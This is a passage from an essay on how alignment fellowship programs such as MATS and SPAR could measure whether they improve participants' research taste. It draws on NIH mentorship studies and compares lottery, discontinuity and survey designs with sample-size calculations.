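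The cutoff isn't perfectly sharp, because NIH staff have some discretion over which applications to fund. Many unsuccessful applicants also probably trained with a mentor anyway, using other money. An earlier paper, Jacob and Lefgren's *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, suggests other funding as one reason why the NIH's standard research grants, which go to more established scientists, raised publications by only 7%. The 20% is therefore an estimate of what the grant added to the applicants' other options, and the effect of postdoctoral training itself could be much larger.

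Random assignment is the most direct way to deal with selection, and it is possible with mentors. Eesley and Wang's *Social Influence in Career Choice* studied an entrepreneurship class that randomly assigned each student a mentor who either was or wasn't an entrepreneur. Students whose mentor was an entrepreneur were more likely to go into entrepreneurial careers, and the effect was strongest for those whose parents weren't entrepreneurs. The mentors seem to have mainly affected whether students joined an early-stage company.

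A lottery paired students with mentors, so the students' existing interests can't explain the difference. The experiment involved a class, which is closer in scale to a short alignment program than a doctorate is. Everyone had a mentor, so the experiment tested the effect of having one kind of mentor instead of another. It measured career choice, not judgment, and an entrepreneur might persuade a student to join a start-up without making her better at predicting which start-ups will succeed.

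### What carries over to a short program in a young field

The NIH results are encouraging for alignment programs that want to bring people into the field. Most of the applicants had never published, and the program moved a substantial number of them from medical practice into research. MATS may similarly bring in people who would otherwise have stayed at technology companies. It probably changes less for applicants who already have offers for alignment research jobs.

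The size of the NIH effect can't be applied directly to a twelve-week program, because two years is almost nine times as long. If the 72% gain had grown in proportion to time, twelve weeks would have produced about 8%. Nobody knows whether it grows that way, and the first few months could matter more than later ones. A fellow who stays for a year-long extension has an experience much closer to an associate's, but she has been selected twice, once for the original program and again for the extension.

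The draft also gave NIH an extraordinary concentration of talent, which Azoulay and colleagues doubt other institutions could easily reproduce. NIH has since spent heavily on a program that trains students as both doctors and scientists. It had supported more than 10,000 people by 2016, but experts still worry about a shortage of such researchers. A large MATS cohort brings many able people together, and alumni value their peers highly, so some of the benefit could come from the other fellows. Neither the NIH study nor Waldinger's can separate the influence of mentors from the influence of peers.

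The grant studies suggest that the effect of getting into MATS could shrink as more rejected applicants get into other programs, even if MATS mentors teach as well as before.

Alignment programs may also be too young for some benefits to be visible. The future prizewinners' students trailed for about ten years before they pulled ahead, and the earliest MATS alumni finished their first program less than five years ago. If good mentors teach people to choose slow, important problems, an evaluation based on early citations could rank those mentors' fellows below other mentors' fellows.

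The result most likely to carry over to alignment is that mentors influence the direction of people's work. It appears in the postdocs' patenting, the associates' laboratory methods and the students' choice of careers, across three quite different settings and study designs. Azoulay and colleagues think the NIH influence lasted partly because medical schools were growing quickly and hired many alumni, who then worked alongside people with the same training. Alignment is also growing quickly, and former fellows already run some of its organizations, so the preferences of today's mentors could shape the field for a long time.

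In medicine, some of those preferences eventually proved to be good. Joseph Goldstein and Michael Brown, two NIH alumni, had seen patients there with inherited high cholesterol. They later found that a missing receptor caused it, which won them a Nobel Prize and helped lead to statins. An alignment mentor may pass on a preference for certain problems just as effectively, long before anyone can tell whether those problems were worth choosing.

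## Study designs open to alignment programs

Alignment programs already have much of what a comparison study needs. They reject far more people than they admit, usually after scoring them, and they can contact everyone who applied. A study could be as simple as surveying rejected applicants or as demanding as assigning places by lottery. Simpler designs make it harder to rule out selection as an explanation for the results, and any design would need to include a test of research taste to measure it.

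### Surveying near-miss applicants

Impact Academy, which trains people for careers tackling global problems, has surveyed rejected applicants to its Future Academy, a six-month program that ended in April 2023. According to its *Future Academy Impact Evaluation and Retrospective*, it offered the top 30 a $20 gift card to answer some questions, and 14 did. Staff then scored how much each person's career seemed likely to contribute to the world. The rejected applicants' total, scaled up to match the 21 fellows, was about 40% lower than the fellows' total.

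The gap depends on very few people. Two of the 14 got the top score of 10, and after scaling they accounted for 30 of their group's 46.5 points. If one more had scored 10, the gap would have been a little under a quarter. Staff scored the fellows, but not the rejected applicants, at the start of the program, so some of the gap may have existed already. Impact Academy admits that it was an obviously biased judge of its own program.

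Uneven response rates are another problem. At least 85% of fellows answered each survey, compared with 47% of rejected applicants. Rejected applicants whose careers have stalled may not want to tell the program that turned them down, and those with good new jobs may not bother to reply.

This design doesn't isolate the program's effect, but it is much better than surveying alumni alone. It would provide evidence about taste if both groups took a test of taste. For MATS, the obvious comparison group is the roughly 63 people on its waiting list for summer 2026, whom mentors had considered good enough to rank.

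### How many people a study needs

Small studies miss small effects. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) gives the standard calculation. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

Here *d* is the program's effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, so a program with no effect has a 5% chance of appearing to have one. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, which is a four in five chance of detecting an effect of size *d*.

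| Effect on taste | People per group, with a perfect test | People per group, if half the variance in scores is noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 392 | 785 |
| 0.3 | 174 | 349 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 126 |

Noise doubles the required sample size because it spreads the scores out without moving the two groups further apart. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations on taste becomes a difference of only 0.14 standard deviations in scores.

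MATS's own taste test may be less noisy than that. Its estimated reliability of 0.78 would reduce the 785 to about 500. But MATS has considered cutting the test to one part to save applicants' time, which would raise the number to about 610. Both figures are probably optimistic, since applicants take the two parts together and a bad day would affect both. Planning for a test that is half noise is therefore a sensible precaution.

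With 120 admitted and 63 waitlisted people, the smallest difference in scores that MATS could reliably detect is about 0.44. That threshold would rise to 0.58 if only 90% of admitted people and 47% of waitlisted people took the test. A null result wouldn't show that the program has no effect. Even if all 183 people took the test and the two groups had equal average scores, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.30 to 0.30, so the program might well have an effect of 0.2. In the debate that followed the 2026 audit, one commenter worried that an underpowered study would make a good program look useless. Another replied that concluding a program doesn't work requires a separate test of whether the data rule out any effect large enough to matter.

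### A discontinuity in stored scores

Laura Thomas-Walters, who wrote the audit, proposed a regression discontinuity that would use records programs already hold. An evaluator would take old application scores, look up what applicants were doing eighteen months after the decision, and check whether outcomes jump at the admission cutoff. Her main outcome was full-time work in AI safety, and her second was publications. Both are usually public, so nobody would have to answer a survey.

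This design handles selection better than a simple comparison with near-miss applicants, because it adjusts for their lower scores. But her outcomes don't isolate taste, since a jump in research jobs could come from better judgment or from the résumé line, contacts and references that alumni told MATS had helped them.

MATS would also have trouble finding the right cutoff. The composite score only determined which applicants reached the mentors, and the mentors ranked none of those who had barely passed. Comparing people just above and just below that cutoff would therefore mostly mean comparing two groups of rejected applicants. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* also lists people below the cutoff who advanced anyway, including 14 with high coding scores and 133 whom a language model had recommended to particular streams.

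An evaluator could do better by lining up all the mentors' lists at the point where offers stopped and comparing the last people to get offers with the first who didn't. Most lists are short, though, so neighbors on a list may differ quite a lot.

Discontinuity designs also need far more people than the table suggests. *A general characterization of optimal tie-breaker designs* (2022) notes that their estimates typically have much higher variance than those from a randomized trial. The evaluator has to separate the effect of admission from that of scores, even though everyone above the cutoff was admitted. If scores are evenly spread on both sides and the evaluator fits a straight line to each, the study needs four times as many people as a randomized trial. Detecting an effect of 0.2 with a perfect test would take nearly 1,600 people per group. With MATS's 183 people, the smallest detectable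 difference would be almost 0.9.

Even published regression discontinuity studies often have too little statistical power. *On the reliability of published findings using the regression discontinuity design* (2021) examined 64 analyses in political science and found that only 22% had 80% power to detect an effect of 0.2. *Small Study Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2022) cites one review in which the median study had more than 21,000 observations, and another in which the median was about 1,000 and the smallest study had 185.

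MATS received just over 7,000 completed applications across five cohorts, according to its *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* But a selective program's cutoff is far into the tail of the scores, so there are few applicants near it to compare. *Small Study Regression Discontinuity Designs* warns that the total sample size is misleading in such cases. Before summer 2026, streams mostly reviewed their own applicants, so the older scores may not be comparable.

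Using old scores raises a question of consent, because applicants gave their information for an admission decision. Thomas-Walters said programs would need new permission or a documented legal basis, and should remove names before the analysis. She suggested adding a consent checkbox to future application forms. Asking at that stage would also reduce bias in the sample, since people who are asked years later may refuse because of how their careers turned out.

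Another commenter disliked retrospective studies because a program could run the analysis privately and publish only a favorable result. A program can address this by publicly registering which outcomes it will measure and how it will analyze them before anyone looks at the data. Whoever codes the applicants' careers shouldn't know who was admitted.

### A lottery near the cutoff

In a tie-breaker design, a program admits its strongest applicants, rejects the weakest and draws lots among those in between. Researchers have used such designs for scholarships and clinical trials. Because chance decides who in the middle group gets in, later differences between winners and losers show the program's effect on that group, apart from luck in the draw. If the outcome measured is a good test of taste, these differences show the program's effect on taste.

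Owen and Varian (2018), in *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design*, showed that the estimate gets more precise as the lottery covers a larger share of applicants. In their simplest model, with evenly spread scores, a study with no lottery needs four times as many people as a full randomized trial, while one that draws lots for the middle half needs about 1.7 times as many. A larger lottery gives the program less choice over whom to admit. Kluger and Owen (2021), in *Kernel regression analysis of tie-breaker designs*, found that wider lotteries also help when the relationship between scores and outcomes isn't assumed to be a straight line.

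Animal Advocacy Careers, which advises people who want to help animals, ran randomized trials of two of its services. *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* reports the results for 134 people who applied for a one-hour advising call and 321 who applied for a nine-week online course. Half of each group was offered the service, and the other half was turned down. Six months later, those offered a service reported more promising changes on most measures. But more people had dropped out of the control groups, and when another organization reanalyzed the data, none of the differences was statistically significant. Animal Advocacy Careers also looked people up on LinkedIn, which avoids most of the dropout problem. Those results seemed promising too, though the follow-up lasted only 7.5 to 13 months.

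Several people in the 2026 debate thought a lottery for MATS places would be unfair, since a place can matter so much to someone's career. One commenter replied that the ranking among the best applicants is mostly noise, so a lottery would be fair if MATS explained it beforehand. He also suggested giving applicants who lost the lottery a certificate saying they had been good enough for a place. This would be kinder to them and would also make the study more informative. If employers valued the certificate nearly as much as a place, much of the credential effect would disappear from the comparison, and any remaining difference in careers would be more likely to come from what fellows learned or whom they met.

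### Delayed entry

A program could also admit everyone in the lottery but randomly decide who starts now and who joins the next cohort. MATS runs three cohorts a year, so the second group would wait only a few months. Both groups would take a test of research taste after the first group finished and just before the second started.

Both groups eventually attend the program, so nobody loses a place. Both can also already tell employers that MATS accepted them, which largely removes the credential effect. The design isolates the program's effect on taste over a few months, but it can't measure longer-term effects because both groups will have attended by then.

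People may also behave differently while they wait. Someone with a guaranteed place might take a holiday instead of the research job she would otherwise have found, which would make the program look better than it is. The strongest people might accept other jobs and never join. MATS would also have to reserve places in the next cohort, and a mentor who wants someone now might not be mentoring when that cohort starts.

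### Random assignment to mentors

When two mentors want the same applicant and she would be happy with either, the program could assign her to one by coin toss. This would test whether fellows take on their own mentor's judgments. It would not measure the effect of the program as a whole, because everyone in the coin toss is admitted.

A program could randomly assign each fellow to one of two mentors, then have all fellows and mentors judge the same 100 pairs of research proposals. The informative pairs are those on which a fellow's two possible mentors disagree. Safety researchers in Baig and colleagues' study agreed 53% of the time, so there might be about 47 such pairs. If mentors have no influence, fellows will side with their own mentor on about half of them. With 40 fellows, the study could detect a rise from 50% to between 55% and 56%, assuming that fellows' prior leanings toward one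 mentor or the other have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points.

MATS could therefore learn something useful from a single cohort, but it probably couldn't find out which mentors have the most influence. Filan's *MATS mentor selection* describes one program in which the median scholar shared a mentor with just one other person.

### What pooling adds and what it blurs

If MATS filled half of the places in a cohort of 120 by lottery, with two entrants per place, it would get 60 winners and 60 losers. Reaching 392 people per group would take about seven cohorts, or more than two years. Reaching 785 per group would take more than four years.

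Pooling several programs would be faster, but many are small. ARENA takes about 30 people at a time, and LASR Labs, a research program in London, takes 12 to 16. SPAR would help the most because it is part-time and remote and accepted about 300 people in one round. If SPAR and MATS each filled half of their places by lottery, together they would add about 210 people to each group every round.

An estimate that pools MATS and SPAR might not describe either program. Suppose MATS improves taste by 0.3 and SPAR by 0.1. The pooled effect would be about 0.16, because most participants would come from SPAR, and a funder might wrongly conclude that MATS's full-time mentoring does little. The study should report each program separately, even though those estimates will be much less precise. Pooling MATS cohorts creates a milder version of the same problem, since the program's mentors and admission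 process change between cohorts.

Programs would also have to coordinate, because someone who loses the MATS lottery may enter SPAR's. They would need to share a list of applicants and use the same test of research taste.

### One study in detail

MATS and SPAR could test whether they teach research taste by filling some places by lottery over three or four rounds. Each mentor would name the applicants they definitely want and a larger group they would accept for their remaining places, and an outside team would draw lots within that group. Everyone would take a test of research taste when they applied, and the lottery's winners and losers would take it again 6 and 18 months after the draw. The 18-month results would also reflect what people had learned in extensions and jobs.

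The test would have 60 questions about which of two research ideas worked better or which of two odd results turned out to be a bug. Researchers would supply the questions from finished but unpublished work, so that nobody could look up the answers. Each sitting would need new questions of similar difficulty. MATS couldn't reuse its 2026 test, in which applicants evaluate a research direction in a scenario about nanobots, because people would remember it or discuss it with friends.

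With 60 questions, luck gives each person's score a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. If true accuracy varies between people by the same amount, half the variance is noise, as in the table. An effect of 0.2 would then be a gain of only 1.3 points. Comparing 60 winners with 60 losers in one MATS cohort could detect a gain of about five points, so a single round would be worth running if mentoring has a large effect.

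The outside team would score everyone against two answer keys, the actual results of the experiments and the answers of the mentor whose lottery the person had entered. Losers could be scored on both because they had also entered a particular mentor's lottery. Comparing the two scores would show whether winners had become more accurate or had only picked up their mentor's opinions. A few questions would ask for written reasons, and graders would score these without knowing who wrote them, whether the writer had won a place, or which test they came from.

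Winners and losers would also submit the first project they had chosen for themselves since the draw, or a short plan for one if an employer had set all their work. A panel of researchers with rival views would judge whether it was worth doing. This measure is the closest in the study to problem judgment, but also the noisiest. Agreement of 53% between two judges implies a correlation of only about 0.09 between their scores, so each project would need about ten judges to reduce noise to half the variance in its average score. The panel might therefore read a random sample of 150 projects per group, or 3,000 readings in total, which could detect an effect of about 0.46.

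AI help could ruin the test, since current models are good at these predictions and MATS has already flagged applicants for misusing AI. Participants should answer half the questions without AI on a supervised video call, and the other half with a model the study gives everyone. The second half may better reflect how they will work.

Adjusting for scores on the first test would make the estimate more precise. If those scores correlate at 0.5 with later ones, the study needs about 590 people per group instead of 785. It could reach that in three rounds, or four if a fifth of the participants dropped out. Paying everyone $150 for each later test would cost about $350,000, which is half a percent of what funders have put into AI safety talent programs. Mentors shouldn't see the first test scores. If they used them to choose the lottery group, scores within the group would vary less and predict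 later scores less well.

Before the first draw, the team would register its main outcome, accuracy about experimental results at six months, and its plan for handling missing participants. It would also commit to publishing whatever it found.

Some losers will get similar training elsewhere. Four of the 14 rejected applicants who replied to Impact Academy had done something like its program. If 30% of losers received equally good mentoring, the difference between the groups would shrink by 30%, and the study would need about twice as many people. This problem is probably getting worse as new programs open, such as the fellowship that OpenAI (2026) announced for September 2026 to February 2027. Losers could also reapply to MATS, as many applicants do, and get into one of the four or five cohorts it will admit before the 18-month test.

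The team should therefore compare everyone according to the original draw and record what each person did afterward. Dropping applicants who lost the draw but found another program would leave a weaker comparison group, since they were probably among the most capable. The full comparison would measure the effect of offering someone a place, given the alternatives available to them. MATS needs to know this effect when it makes an offer, but it may be much smaller than the effect of mentoring compared with no mentoring.

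### The argument over randomizing admission

Ryan Kidd opposed randomizing admission to MATS. He described mentors as the program's main client because they volunteer their time and are harder to find than strong fellows. Mentors decide whom to take, and the best mentors only want to work with the best people. MATS cannot make them accept others. A lottery among candidates each mentor has already called acceptable would partly address this objection, though mentors would still sometimes lose their preferred candidate. Some mentors might refuse to take part, and the results would then apply only to those who agreed.

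He also thought that a slightly worse cohort could do serious harm, because advanced AI may be only a few years away and top mentors' time is scarce. The loss is small, though, in the running example, where the score is half noise. If MATS admitted the top 60 of 2,200 applicants outright and drew lots for 60 more places among the next 120, the cohort's average taste would fall by less than 0.05 standard deviations. The loss could be larger if mentors' judgments are more accurate than that score, and even a small drop in the average could mean losing one brilliant researcher. But if mentors can't reliably recognize brilliant newcomers, they are already turning some away.

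Kidd's objection about timing is harder to answer. He said that the most important results of MATS, such as new organizations and leading roles, typically appear 6 to 18 months after the program. One of his critics thought that measuring faster careers might take three to five years of follow-up. A test of research taste would give an answer sooner, but it would leave out most of what Kidd cares about. Thomas-Walters argued that urgency favors her retrospective study, which wouldn't require randomizing anyone or asking a mentor to take a fellow he hadn't chosen. She is right about careers, but the closest equivalent for taste would be to retest the 393 people who took the 2026 test, about a quarter of whom made a mentor's list. MATS could do that now, but the people on the lists already had better scores on average, and mentors may have used the scores to pick them.

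Several people also objected that a study near the cutoff would miss the fellows who matter most. Someone who had rated hundreds of applicants for ML4Good said the program existed mainly for its best three participants, and that people admitted near the bottom never seemed to end up among the best. Thomas-Walters replied that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a program may make the largest difference for those near the cutoff. She also thought the effect near the cutoff was the most useful number for a funder deciding whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, though not for deciding whether the program should exist.

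Her reply is more convincing for jobs than for taste. The most talented people may well find a job anyway, but they may also learn the most from a good mentor. Nobody has data on this, and it would be hard to get. *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need* (2024) describes how to randomize while favoring some people, so MATS could give its strongest applicants a 90% chance of a place instead of a guarantee. But if 40 people had that chance, only about four would be turned away, and comparing 36 people with four could detect only effects of about 1.5 standard deviations or larger. To learn much, MATS would have to turn away several outstanding people in every cohort for years.

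The same ML4Good rater pointed out that some cutoffs aren't arbitrary, since a program with room for 25 people might admit only the 15 who meet its standard. A discontinuity design still works in that case if staff don't bend the standard to admit favorites, and the rater expected little difference between the 15th and 16th applicants. A lottery is much harder to justify, because the program would be leaving places empty to create a comparison group. This objection doesn't apply to MATS, which has a waiting list.

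Kidd doubted that a randomized study would have much impact. He thought it might show how mentored programs compare with other uses of AI safety money, many of which were already well funded. A commenter from global health replied that a trial can also show which parts of a program work, for example by finding that fellows get more jobs but not better ones.

### Whether anyone has begun

As of early December 2026, no program appears to have announced a lottery for places or a retest of rejected applicants. The closest thing is the comparison group that ML4Good hopes to add. Kairos, which runs SPAR, is building a database of program participants and job applicants who agree to share their information. This would make it easier to follow people across programs. The taste assessment that MATS gave applicants for winter 2027 should also provide starting scores for many of the people MATS rejects.
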